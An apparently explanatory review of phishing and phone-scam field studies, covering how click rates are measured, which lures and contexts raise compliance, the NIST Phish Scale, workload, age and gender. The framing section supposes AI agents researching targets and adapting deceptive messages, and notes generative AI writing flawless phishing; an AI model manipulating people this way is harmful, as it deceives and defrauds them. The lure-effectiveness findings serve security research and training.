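# Predicting who will be manipulated by AI agents: the evidence from phishing and phone-scam field studies

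## How field studies measure whether people comply

Social engineering means deceiving someone into doing or disclosing something that helps the attacker. Phishing does this by email, spear phishing by email tailored to one recipient, and vishing by phone call. Many organisations send their own staff harmless imitations, known as simulated phishing, to find out who complies and to teach those who do. Researchers use the same exercises to study who falls for deception, and when.

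At noon on a Monday in November 2022, the security team of a large organisation sent a simulated phishing email to 12,639 staff addresses. The lure (the story a deceptive message tells) was that a security gateway had held back some mail, which the recipient could release by following a link. Each copy had an invisible image and a link unique to its recipient. The team's server logged an open when a mail program fetched the image and a click when someone followed the link. People who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise and how to spot phishing, a method called embedded training. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, who had helped write the email, analysed the anonymous log in *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023). The log ran until Wednesday afternoon. They excluded events that came from mail companies' servers, as well as people who read the email in a web browser, where the organisation's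 settings blocked the image. That left 2,375 people who had opened the email and 285 who had clicked.

The click rate was 12% of people who opened the email, or about 2% of all addresses. Neither figure is quite right. The 12% excludes people who read the subject line and chose not to open the email. The 2% counts former employees' unread mailboxes as people who resisted, and it omits clicks made from webmail.

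Exercises of this kind supply much of the direct evidence on who complies with deceptive messages in ordinary working life. It is unclear how well that evidence predicts who will comply when an AI system researches a target, writes to that person individually and adapts its approach during the exchange. The November email went out once, in near-identical copies, and recipients could not question or argue with the sender. Results from mass email should carry over fairly well if compliance depends mostly on lasting features of the person, but they will be a poor guide if it depends mostly on how well a message suits the person and the moment, and an attacker can tailor messages on demand.

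### What counts as complying

*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) defines susceptibility as the probability that a recipient performs the action a fraudulent message requests. This probability depends on the combination of person, message and situation. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers measure the share of people who took some action that a server could log, and the result varies greatly with the action they choose.

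*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these rates for 19,341 faculty and staff at one research university, who received 192,840 simulated phishing emails in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. The table shows these rates beside the averages that Sommestad and Karlzén calculated across many field experiments.

| Outcome | What produces the record | Hydari and colleagues | Sommestad and Karlzén |
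|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the email | Mail program fetches a hidden image | 35.15% | – |
| Clicking the link | Browser requests the recipient's own link | 12.47% | 24% |
| Entering a password | Recipient submits a form on a fake page | 2.99% | 21% |
| Opening an attachment | Recipient opens the file | – | 6% |
| Running a file | Program starts on the recipient's computer | – | 2% |
| Reporting the email | Recipient presses a report button | 5.62% | – |

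The university's opening and password rates cover only the campaigns that recorded those actions. The averages in the last column come from different studies with different lures, so 24% for clicking and 21% for typing a password do not mean that seven in eight people who clicked went on to type one.

The share of clickers who go further varies from place to place. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took what the researchers call a dangerous action, such as submitting a password or enabling macros in a document, on 4.14%. That is nearly three-quarters of the clicks, far more than in the university studies. Part of the gap comes from how the study counted clicks and dangerous actions. Three of the eight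 emails carried attachments, and the company could not tell when someone opened a file without enabling macros, so the researchers set clicks equal to dangerous actions for those three. For data protection reasons, the company also never checked whether submitted passwords were real, so fake ones counted as dangerous actions too.

Lain and colleagues also report that 32.1% of the employees clicked at least once over eight emails. The 5.67% rate is lower because it is the share of emails that led to a click, not the share of people who clicked. The cumulative share of people rises with each extra email, so comparing it between two organisations means little unless both sent about the same number.

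Reporting an email is a separate behaviour from not clicking on it. Someone can click, realise the mistake and then report. In the company study, 6% of untrained employees who had taken the dangerous action reported the email straight away. Hydari and colleagues therefore use a category called safe handling for people who report without clicking.

All these outcomes cover only a small part of a real attack. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (Althobaiti and Alsufyani, 2024) divides an attack into three phases, in which the attacker chooses and studies a target, contacts and persuades them, and then exploits whatever they gave away. A simulated campaign tests the contact phase, usually with a single message, and stops when the person complies.

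### What each design can establish

In a laboratory sorting task, participants mark the malicious emails in a set. The researcher controls every detail and can learn which cues people can notice. But looking for fakes is a different task from clearing an inbox before a meeting. Sommestad and Karlzén found three tests of whether people's performance on written scenarios matched their behaviour with simulated phishing emails, and only one showed a relationship.

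In surveys, people say what they think or would do about a message they never receive. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable*, had 793 people imagine reviewing a draft phishing exercise for their employer, and varied the details at random. Respondents found the exercise more acceptable if staff had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if clicking led to an interview or dismissal. None of the details significantly changed how likely respondents thought they were to click deliberately, knowing the email was a test. Because the details varied at random, the study is good evidence about what changes opinions, but it cannot show whether respondents would behave as they predicted.

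An uncontrolled campaign records how people behave in their own inboxes but has no comparison group. Most vendor statistics come from such campaigns. KnowBe4 (2026), which sells security training, analysed 42 million simulations sent to 14.8 million users and reported that a year of training cuts phishing susceptibility by 79%, to 4.2%. Training may have caused the drop, but easier emails, the departure of frequent clickers, or growing familiarity with the vendor's templates could also lower the rate. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, even with millions of users, because a larger sample reduces only chance error.

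Embedded training also complicates measurement, because only people who click receive it. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 20.04% of those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next, compared with 9.25% of those who had not. The people who saw the training page had shown themselves more likely to click before any training, so the difference does not show that the page doubled their risk.

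A randomised field trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so that the groups being compared are similar. Lain and colleagues split a company's employees into 12 groups that differed in whether suspicious emails carried a warning, whether clickers saw a training page, and what feedback people received after reporting. With more than 1,200 people in each group, age, job and temperament should balance out, so a later difference in compliance can be attributed to the treatment. Ho, Mirian and colleagues also randomised employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Researchers can assign a warning or a lure at random, but they cannot assign the traits used for prediction, such as age, personality or job, so even the best trial can show only how those traits correlate with compliance.

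### Percentage points and odds ratios

Trials report their results as either a difference in click rates or an odds ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 untrained and 1,000 trained employees receive the same email, and 120 of the untrained and 100 of the trained click. The click rates are 12% and 10%, a difference of two percentage points. The odds of clicking are the number who click divided by the number who do not, which is 120/880 (0.136) for the untrained group and 100/900 (0.111) for the trained group. Dividing the trained group's odds by the untrained group's gives an odds ratio of 0.81. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

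The odds ratio is convenient for statistical models, but the practical effect it represents depends on how tempting the lure was to begin with. An odds ratio of 0.81 lowers the click rate from 2% to about 1.6% for a weak lure, and from 30% to about 26% for a strong one.

### Faults in the count

Automatic scanners inflate the counts of opens and clicks. Mail systems fetch images and follow links before a message reaches anyone, and a server logs these visits as if a person had made them unless someone filters them out. Zhuo and colleagues discarded events from the IP addresses of mail and hosting companies. Ho and colleagues had to drop all clicks from Microsoft's IP addresses, because a wrong setting had let Microsoft's crawler visit the links in some campaigns.

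Idle accounts and unread mail lower the measured click rate. Ho and colleagues removed anyone who had not logged in during the study, which left 19,789 people. Lain and colleagues had no record of which emails were opened, so it is unknown how many of the unclicked emails made a reader suspicious and how many were never read. Sommestad and Karlzén found that only ten of 48 papers clearly checked whether the emails arrived, and five whether recipients read them. They also describe an experiment that began with a genuine informational email. About 40% of recipients clicked its link, and the other 60% would have been counted as vigilant if the email had been a simulated attack.

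Security teams usually exempt simulated phishing emails from spam filters, since otherwise the exercise would test the filter. The resulting rates measure how people respond to messages that reach them, so they overstate the success of a real campaign that loses some of its messages to filters. When the exemption fails, the rates instead understate how often people fall for the messages they receive. At the medical centre, a faulty setting quarantined nearly all the emails meant for one untrained cohort in each of two months. The researchers excluded those cohorts. Including them would have made untrained staff look harder to fool and the training look less effective.

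Most of these faults distort absolute rates more than comparisons. Zhuo and colleagues point out that people who block images should be spread evenly across randomly assigned versions of an email, so a difference between versions should still show up even if the overall rate is wrong. Random assignment does not correct the error in an absolute estimate such as "12% of staff would fall for this."

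### Clicks against leaked passwords

Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* (2026) questions whether the click rate is the right measure. Pistachio sells phishing simulations and training to the small and medium-sized businesses the report describes. It sent 2,473,158 simulated attacks, the headline figure in Townsend (2026), *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, to 1,288 organisations. However, it drew its conclusions from only the 648 organisations with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users. The part that tracks behaviour over the year covers 354,962 simulations, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*.

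Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) found that 1.57% of users gave away a password in their first phishing simulation, and that more users reported that first email than clicked on it. Clicks and leaked passwords then rose to a peak at about six months. By the twelfth month, clicks had fallen 27% from that peak and leaked passwords had fallen 41%, so tracking only clicks would have missed the larger drop.

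The data cannot establish Pistachio's claim that the pattern shows growing resilience. The company had no untrained group for comparison, and the groups tested at each stage overlapped but were not identical. Measuring from the peak also makes a decline almost certain. Users received fewer tests at the later stage, an average of 2.8 each against 3.5, so they had fewer chances to click, leak or report. Pistachio emphasizes that users ended the year reporting emails nearly twice as often as they clicked, but reports had fallen by 19% since the peak, and the ratio improved only because clicks fell faster. The company recommends tests whose difficulty adapts to each user, and it promotes its own product for this on the same page.

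The narrower point is better supported. Fewer tests or a change in who was present would probably lower clicks and leaks together, so the gap between 27% and 41% suggests that what people do after clicking can change independently of whether they click. In most attacks, the harm comes from that later step.

### What researchers may not send

Field studies can use only lures that an employer will tolerate. Schwab and colleagues describe the public outrage after Tribune Publishing, a newspaper company, sent staff a simulated email promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 following years of layoffs and pay cuts. In the company study by Lain and colleagues, a simulated CEO fraud message caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it. Zhuo and colleagues piloted a link disguised as a familiar internal address on the organisation's IT staff. Eleven of the 56 who opened that version clicked,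 compared with three of the 79 who saw the undisguised link. The researchers and the IT department judged the disguised link too difficult for other staff and left it out of the main campaign.

Criminals work under no such restraint, so published rates probably understate what the most manipulative lures would achieve.

Asking for consent makes a study less realistic, because people who know that a test is coming behave differently. Only three of the 48 papers that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed clearly describe obtaining informed consent, and 17 mention telling participants afterwards. Lain and colleagues did neither, on the grounds that the company already ran such exercises and its staff knew this. It would be harder to justify a long, personal, adaptive deception on those grounds than a single email about held mail.

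### The evidence in aggregate

Sommestad and Karlzén searched the literature in March 2019 and found 48 papers reporting field experiments on email phishing. Across 145 measurements, the mean susceptibility was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 24%. Despite the narrow interval, average rates ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the conditions, and Sommestad and Karlzén attribute more than 99% of the variation between studies to something other than chance. The 21% mean is therefore not a general click rate that applies to any new message.

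Averaging across unlike studies can even make the less effective kind of email look more effective. In the pooled figures, the compliance rate was 36% for emails from apparent strangers and 20% for emails from trusted senders. But in one experiment that compared the two directly, it was 16% for a stranger's message and 72% for one that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew.

Comparisons within a study are safer, and the same paper reports these as relative risks, meaning the rate under one condition divided by the rate under another. Adapting the email to its audience multiplied compliance by 1.5, and using an established persuasion tactic such as an appeal to authority multiplied it by 2.6. Training multiplied it by 0.4, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 1.3, which includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. Swapping one lure for a better one had the largest effect, a factor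 of 5.9. That estimate is somewhat inflated because the paper always divides the more successful email's rate by the other's, so the ratio could never fall below 1, but the lower end of its interval is still 4.3.

Sommestad and Karlzén sort the possible causes of compliance into the message, the recipient and the situation. Of the 140 statistical tests they found, 116 concerned the recipient's personality, age, gender, knowledge or experience, 16 concerned the message, and one concerned the situation. Of the 116 recipient tests, 67 found no significant relationship and six gave mixed results.

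Studies that found no significant effect of personal traits may have been too small to detect one. The median study had 248 participants. If they were split into two equal groups with click rates near 21%, the rates would have to differ by about ten percentage points to be significant on a standard test. Only three papers reported calculating the required sample size in advance. Personal traits may well change click rates by a few points, and samples of this size could have missed that. They would have been much less likely to miss an effect as large as the lure's, which is a reason to examine the message and the situation before the person.

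## How the message and the moment affect compliance

Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent its staff ten different simulated phishing emails. Ho and colleagues report the share of staff who clicked on each, which ranged from under 2% to over 30%. All ten emails were stock templates from the security vendor Proofpoint, so none was tailored to the hospital.

| Lure | Apparent sender and story | Recipients | Click rate |
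|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | IT security has suspended the account after suspicious activity | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| Stolen login | IT support says hackers have the password; reset it or lose access | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Benefits enrolment | Human resources says open enrolment is approaching | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Shared document | A stranger has shared a file | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Medical document | An unfamiliar "Dr." wants a shared file reviewed quickly | 18,438 | 9.20% |
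| Document to sign | Someone at what sounds like a financial firm has sent documents | 23,526 | 9.63% |
| Evacuation plan | Human resources wants a signature on a new building plan | 17,359 | 10.33% |
| Speeding ticket | A traffic authority wants a fine paid before it rises | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| Dress code | Human resources announces new rules and warns of discipline | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| Vacation policy | Human resources announces new vacation and sick-leave rules | 17,923 | 30.80% |

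These rates combine trained and untrained staff, but training did not create the spread. Among untrained staff, 1.62% clicked on the password-reset email and 31.02% on the vacation-policy email. Timing could matter more. The hospital divided its staff into four groups that received the emails in different orders, and the password-reset and dress-code emails each went to only about a quarter of the staff, so their rates may partly reflect the month they were sent. But the stolen-login and vacation-policy emails reached most of the staff, and their click rates differ just as much.

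The vacation email drew four times the click rate of the benefits email, although both appeared to come from human resources and concerned what employees get from their employer. Ho and colleagues did not test why. The reason may be that open enrolment happens every year while a change to time off is news, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

### Persuasion cues

Researchers who try to explain such gaps usually code each email for persuasion cues. These include authority (the request seems to come from someone entitled to make it), urgency (it demands quick action), scarcity (it offers something in short supply), liking (the sender seems friendly or familiar), and social proof (it suggests that other people have already complied).

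Hydari and colleagues summarise the main field tests and report that the effects of persuasion techniques differ between populations and workplaces. Wright and colleagues (2014) found that liking, scarcity, social proof and reciprocity, in which the sender appears to have done the recipient a favour, could raise compliance. Williams and colleagues (2018) found effects for authority and urgency in data on about 62,000 employees. In a test by Goel and colleagues (2017), 37.3% of the students who received a message threatening their course registration fell for it.

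The click rates for the hospital's ten emails do not clearly fit these findings. Four emails threatened a loss or a penalty (the two account notices, the speeding ticket and the dress code), and their click rates ranged from 1.82% to 27.65%, nearly the full range for the ten. Four invoked the authority of human resources, with click rates from 7.62% to 30.80%. Ho and colleagues describe the most successful email as simply announcing a new policy.

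This does not refute the field tests, because a cue always reaches the recipient inside a story, and comparing two emails also measures the effects of every other difference between their stories. To isolate the effect of one cue, a study has to keep the story fixed and add or remove that cue at random. Otherwise, the number of different emails limits what the study can show about cues, even if thousands of people receive each one.

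A larger collection of emails shows a similar pattern. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 96 campaigns that a German security company ran for 36 organisations, with 68,742 delivered emails. Emails about limited offers and unmissable events, which rely on scarcity, had a click rate of 12.5%. Warnings that someone had compromised the recipient's account had a click rate of 3.3%, not far above the rates for the two account notices in San Diego.

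Braun and colleagues suggest that frightening messages make people careful. However, 83% of the account warnings led to a page with a login form, while only 2% of the limited offers did. The form itself cannot have put recipients off, because they see it only after clicking, but emails written to collect passwords may differ in other ways from emails written only to attract a click. Among campaigns that used a form, limited offers still had a click rate of 24%, against 3% for account warnings, although the 24% rests on only 382 emails. Account warnings were weak at two very different sets of workplaces, so the effect is probably real, but fear may not be the reason. People may simply recognise a fake account warning, because it is what many of them picture when they think of phishing.

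### A large gap and a small share of variance

Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis found that the lure was the strongest influence on compliance, but their 2024 experiment seems to contradict this. The experiment used repeated measures, with the same people receiving several different scams. Which scam a person received explained only 6% of the variance in clicking and 3% of the variance in running code. None of the other variables they examined was robustly related to either outcome.

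A figure of 6% is compatible with a very large gap in click rates between lures, even though it sounds like a weak effect. This is because clicking is a yes-or-no outcome, and variance works differently for such outcomes than for measurements like height.

If each person scores 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and a share *p* of people click, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). The part of this variance that the lure explains is the average squared difference between each lure's click rate and the overall rate. Suppose 1,000 people receive a weak lure and 2% click, while another 1,000 receive a strong lure and 30% click.

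- The overall click rate is 16%, so the total variance is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134.
- Each lure's rate lies 14 points from the overall rate, so the lure explains 0.14² = 0.0196.
- The lure's share of the variance is 0.0196 / 0.134, or about 15%.

The strong lure is fifteen times as effective as the weak one, but the difference between the lures still leaves 85% of the variance in clicking unexplained. Of the 1,000 people who received the strong lure, 300 clicked and 700 did not, and knowing which email they received does not help to distinguish the two groups.

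The share shrinks further when the outcome is rarer. If the two rates were 1% and 15%, the strong lure would still be fifteen times as effective, but its share of the variance would fall to about 7%. People usually run code less often than they click, which may be why the 2024 experiment found a share of 3% for running code and 6% for clicking.

The same calculation for the hospital's ten emails, weighted by the number of recipients, gives 6.6%, almost exactly the share of variance that Sommestad and Karlzén found. Their result is therefore consistent with the hospital's, even though the hospital's best lure was seventeen times as effective as its worst.

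Much of the other 93% reflects the unpredictability of individual decisions, so it does not measure the influence of personality, knowledge or anything else about the person. If every employee had the same 30.8% chance of clicking on the vacation email, and no employee was more likely than another to click on any of the other nine, only the lure would affect the chance of a click. It would still explain just 6.6%.

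The gap in click rates is the relevant figure for an attacker choosing an email or a security team estimating how many staff will click. For predicting whether one named employee will click on one email, the relevant figure is the share of variance, which is discouragingly low.

### How the NIST Phish Scale rates an email

If lures differ this much, a click rate means little without a measure of how hard the email was to recognise as phishing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to measure this. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes its three-step procedure.

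The rater first counts the visible cues that might reveal the email as phishing. The guide lists 23 kinds in five groups: errors, technical indicators such as a disguised link, visual flaws, features of the language, and common tactics such as a limited-time offer. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones make five cues. A total of 1 to 8 is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

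The second step is to rate how well the email's premise fits the people who will receive it, which the guide calls premise alignment. The rater gives an even number from 0 to 8 for each of five elements:

1. The email imitates a process or practice of the workplace.
2. It is relevant to the recipients' jobs.
3. It fits other events, such as a holiday or the end of the financial year.
4. It makes people worry about what will happen if they do not click.
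5. The recipients have had training or warnings that should help them spot it.

The rating is the sum of the first four minus the fifth, so it ranges from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or less means weak alignment, 11 to 17 medium, and 18 or more strong.

The third step combines the two results:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
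| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose a security team rates an email about a new vacation policy and finds six cues. The team scores the email 6 for imitating a workplace process, 6 for relevance, 2 for outside events, 2 for worry about consequences and 2 for earlier training, which is subtracted. The alignment rating is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 14, which is medium. Because six cues counts as few, the email is rated "very difficult" to detect. Nine more spelling mistakes would raise the count to 15 and lower the rating to "moderately difficult", although the story would be just as appealing.

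The scale handles persuasion awkwardly, because it counts urgency, threats and impersonation of an authority as cues that make an email easier to detect, whereas the field tests found that authority and urgency can raise compliance. Dawkins and Jacobs acknowledge both effects by defining a cue as something that either compels a person to click or alerts them to the fraud, but the scale treats every cue as making the email easier to detect. It can also count a threat twice with opposite effects, once as a cue that makes the email easier to detect and once under the fourth element of alignment, where it makes the email harder to detect.

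### Whether the rating predicts clicks

Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, sent participants at a university four phishing emails and four harmless ones over four weeks. They report that the Phish Scale's scores corresponded closely to the click rates. However, four phishing emails are very few, and their scores could match the order of the click rates by chance. Two of the three researchers also wrote the scale's user guide.

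*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a much larger test at a US financial technology company. Two members of the company's security staff independently rated the difficulty of 19 email templates, and a third helped settle disagreements. Each of 12,511 employees then received one template at random. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

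Rozema and Davis report that difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variance. A direct calculation from the three rates and the number of emails in each category gives about 1.5%. Both figures are small for the reasons already given, and neither makes a doubling of the click rate unimportant. The small number of emails is a more serious limitation. The scale rates emails, and the study used only 19 of them, although it included thousands of employees. One unusually tempting template could have raised the average for the hard category.

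Braun and colleagues rated their emails with the same guide but concluded that difficulty mattered less than the scenario and other features of the campaign. Their result depends heavily on how they averaged.

| Rating | Click rate counting each email equally | Click rate counting each campaign equally |
|---|---|---|
| Least difficult | 8% | 6.5% |
| Moderately to least difficult | 9% | 6.9% |
| Moderately difficult | 7% | 11.8% |
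| Very difficult | 11% | 14.8% |

A few huge mailings dominate the first column. Six campaigns at one organisation supplied 58% of the "moderately difficult" emails, and a single campaign supplied 70% of the "very difficult" ones. The second column weights every campaign equally, and its click rate rises with each step up in difficulty. This is arguably the fairer test, because the scale rates each email once, however many people receive it.

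Braun and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare the effect of difficulty with the effects of other features, including whether the email was spear phishing. All of their spear phishing emails fell into the two hardest categories, so some of the estimated effect of spear phishing may be the effect of premise alignment, which the Phish Scale is meant to capture. The organisations had also agreed the content of their own emails, so the harder ones did not go to a random selection of workplaces.

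Raters do not always agree, either. Two people who independently rated these emails reached a weighted kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Braun and colleagues give the example that one rater may count each sentence of distracting detail as a cue, while another may count each part of a sentence.

The scale seems to separate groups of easy emails from groups of hard ones, but it is too coarse to forecast the click rate of a particular email. An alternative is to estimate an email's difficulty from how people behave. *Avoiding the Hook* (Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues, 2022) used 144 simulated attacks on more than 31,000 people to model how users would perceive an email. This model draws on many lures, but its predictions could still fail for a kind of email missing from the data.

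Better-written phishing emails would weaken the scale. Rozema and Davis point out that generative AI can produce phishing without the poor grammar and other traditional flaws that raters look for. If most emails then have eight cues or fewer, they will fall in the scale's top row, where premise alignment alone decides between two ratings.

### Fit with the recipient's work

NIST's interest in premise alignment came from its own research on why some people click on an email that their colleagues ignore. Slides from NIST show ten click rates between 3.2% and 49.3%, and explain the differences through what the agency calls user context. This is the line of work that Greene and colleagues began in *User context* (2018). The slides name four parts of that context:

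- whether the premise matches the person's expectations and outside events
- which cues the person finds compelling and which suspicious
- what consequences the person is worried about
- how the person checks the message against reality

On this account, the same detail can make a message more convincing to one person and less convincing to another. An email about a late payment looks routine to someone who handles invoices but odd to someone who never does. Fit therefore depends on both the message and the person, and it can change from week to week as the person's work changes.

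The Phish Scale captures only part of this, because it rates how well a premise fits an audience as a whole. When a premise suits a few members of the group very well and the rest hardly at all, Dawkins and Jacobs advise a middling score for relevance. That makes sense for a security team interpreting a company-wide click rate, but it hides the differences between individuals. These differences may account for some of the variance that lures don't explain in mass campaigns, though such campaigns cannot show how much. An attacker who researches each target could exploit these differences.

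The field evidence on how well a message fits its target comes mainly from emails adapted to an organisation. Braun and colleagues studied campaigns in which spear phishing emails used information about the organisation or appeared to come from inside it. These emails had a click rate of 10%, compared with 7% for generic emails. When each campaign is counted equally, the rates were 18.1% and 7.2%. In campaigns with a login form, 4% of spear phishing recipients submitted data, compared with 1% of those who received generic emails. Braun and colleagues also cite a hospital study by Rizzoni and colleagues, with about 6,000 participants, in which the click rate was 3% for a generic email and 55% for a customised one.

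Neither comparison isolates the effect of fit. A customised email usually also has a different story and apparent sender and a more convincing appearance, any of which could explain part of the gap. The 55% comes from one email, so Sommestad and Karlzén's pooled factor of 1.5 for adapted emails is a more cautious estimate of the typical effect.

### Workload and divided attention

Busy people may be more likely to click on phishing emails, because checking whether an email is genuine takes attention and most people open their inbox to get something else done. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility, adds that people who switch between tasks keep some attention on the previous one, which could make them miss warning signs. The review presents this as a reasonable expectation that still needs testing.

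Field evidence on workload is scarce and correlational. Jalali and colleagues found that hospital employees with heavier workloads were more likely to click in a simulated phishing campaign. But workloads were not randomly assigned, and employees with heavier ones may also have different jobs, receive more email and expect more messages from strangers. The correlation therefore does not show that reducing workload would reduce clicking.

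In laboratory studies, researchers can set the participants' workload. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people, mostly students, to stand in for an office worker organising an event. They had to find details in the inbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. Each participant did two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30, and each session included two phishing emails.

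Participants did not click on significantly more phishing emails in the busy session than in the quieter one, even though they were under more pressure. Only three of the 26 finished the busy session early, compared with 14 in the quieter one. During the busy session, participants also spent about half as long reading email, and their eye movements and skin response indicated greater mental strain.

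Each person received two phishing emails per session, so the experiment compared only 52 decisions from the busy session with 52 from the quiet one and could have missed a moderate effect. Participants had also been told to report suspicious emails, which may have kept them alert. Zhuo and colleagues then analyzed the two kinds of phishing email separately. In the busy session, people were more likely to click on emails that seemed related to their task than on unrelated ones, but there was no such difference in the quiet session. General words such as "report" or "document" were enough to make an email seem related.

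That pattern makes sense if busy people attend to whatever seems useful for the job and ignore the rest. It would also explain why a heavier workload might not raise the overall click rate, since more clicks on relevant lures could offset fewer clicks on irrelevant ones. However, Zhuo and colleagues found this pattern in a small sample after their main hypothesis had failed, so a new experiment needs to test it.

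*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect in two online experiments. Participants had to judge emails as well as do a main task that loaded working memory, which holds information for immediate use. A heavier load made them less accurate at detecting phishing. A reminder to watch for phishing improved accuracy and reduced the harm from the memory load, and it made more difference for emails that promised a gain than for emails that threatened a loss. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025), a news release from Lu's university.

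Accounts of the threatening emails conflict. Parker reports that they made people more vigilant even without a reminder, while a co-author told Binghamton University that such messages were the hardest to detect no matter what people did. The published abstract supports only the finding about reminders. It would be unwise to cite the experiments as proof that threats are more or less dangerous to people who are multitasking.

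The two laboratory results are easier to reconcile than they look because the studies measured different outcomes. Lu and colleagues measured whether people could tell phishing from genuine email, and Zhuo and colleagues measured whether people clicked while doing other work. Someone too busy to examine an email may also be too busy to act on it. Distraction could therefore make people worse at detecting phishing without making them more likely to comply, at least when the email is unrelated to their task.

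The kind of mental effort probably matters too. Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated phishing study in which people under high cognitive load were less susceptible, but there the load came from judging whether messages were legitimate. They also cite research by Vishwanath and colleagues in which people with heavy email loads tended to respond out of habit and fell for urgent messages more often. A survey question about workload may not distinguish these two conditions.

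### Timing and device

The Phish Scale includes timing as the third element of alignment, but tests of the scale do not isolate its effect. In the guide's examples, a Valentine's message scores higher around 14 February, and an invitation to an office winter party scores low in midsummer. Canham and colleagues set out to examine the influence of world events, but they collected their data shortly after the pandemic had closed in-person classes, which they say probably affected their findings. Ho and colleagues adjusted for the month in their statistical models, which helps to separate the effects of training from seasonal effects but does not explain what about a given month made people click.

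There is even less evidence about how the hour or day affects compliance. The exercise with the held-back mail went to every recipient at noon on a Monday, so it cannot show whether timing mattered. Organisations could easily test this by sending the same email at randomly chosen times and comparing the click rates, whereas they cannot randomly assign heavy workloads to staff for an experiment.

Dawkins and Jacobs note that the location of cues can also vary with the mail program and device. An email could therefore show more warning signs on a desktop screen than on a phone, yet the Phish Scale gives it a single rating. Simply comparing clicks on phones and computers would not show how much this matters, because people choose when to use each device and may use their phones when they are already in a hurry.

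## Age, personality, knowledge and job role as predictors

Researchers have mostly tried to explain who clicks by studying recipients' traits, but more than half of the tests of such traits that Sommestad and Karlzén collected found no significant relationship. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) reviewed 82 papers that tested how people handled phishing emails or websites, some in the field and some in the laboratory, and found much the same for age and gender.

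| | Studies | No significant difference | More susceptible group, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 26 | 14 | Younger people in nine, older people in two, older women in one |
| Gender | 35 | 24 | Women in nine, men in one, older women in one |

Baki and Verma also pooled the effect sizes and found that, on average, older people and men were better at detecting phishing. However, few papers reported enough detail to be included. For age, Baki and Verma could calculate an effect for only six of the 26 studies, and they dropped at least one of those as an outlier. The pool also left out the largest study in the review, in which Taib and colleagues compared age groups among more than 56,000 people and found older people more susceptible.

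### Age

Kavvadias and Kotsilieris (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Demographic and Psychological Factors in Users’ Susceptibility*, suggest that young people may be overconfident about spotting phishing and that older people may be less familiar with technology. If both are true, middle-aged people should be the least susceptible to phishing.

Results from large workforces only partly fit that prediction. In the company study by Lain and colleagues, employees aged 18 and 19 clicked far more than any other age group. People in their fifties also clicked more than people in their twenties, but employees over 60 were among those who clicked least. The age differences were highly statistically significant but very small, since the published test statistic implies that age explained about 0.16% of the variance in how many of the eight emails a person clicked on.

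In *Experimental Investigation of Demographic Factors Related to Phishing Susceptibility*, Li, Lee and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails to 6,938 faculty and staff at George Mason University in 2018. People over 59 clicked more than other age groups on an IT helpdesk notice and a parcel notice. On a credit card warning, the youngest and oldest groups both clicked more than those in between. With other factors held constant, the odds of clicking on the helpdesk email were about 1.3 times as high for people over 59 as for people under 27, but the two groups hardly differed on the credit card email.

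Age can also matter much more for one email than for another within the same workforce. One of the fifteen largest Dutch municipalities sent its staff a fake notice about updating Microsoft Teams in October 2021 and a fake offer of leftover credit for an end-of-year gift in March 2022. Of the 1,437 employees who received both, about 36% clicked on each, and 28% entered their login details after the Teams email and 21% after the gift email. Employees between 40 and 70 fell for the Teams email more often than average. The age pattern was much weaker for the gift email. The differences between age groups were not significant, but they came fairly close, so age may still have had some effect. The municipality had told everyone how the first deception worked before it sent the second, so it is hard to say whether that explanation or the change of story weakened the pattern.

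### Gender

Researchers have also offered explanations for gender differences in either direction. Kavvadias and Kotsilieris cite research suggesting that women are more cautious online and men take more risks. Sheng and colleagues (2010) found women more susceptible and attributed this to women having less technical experience. Baki and Verma doubted that explanation because in two other studies technical background affected performance and gender did not.

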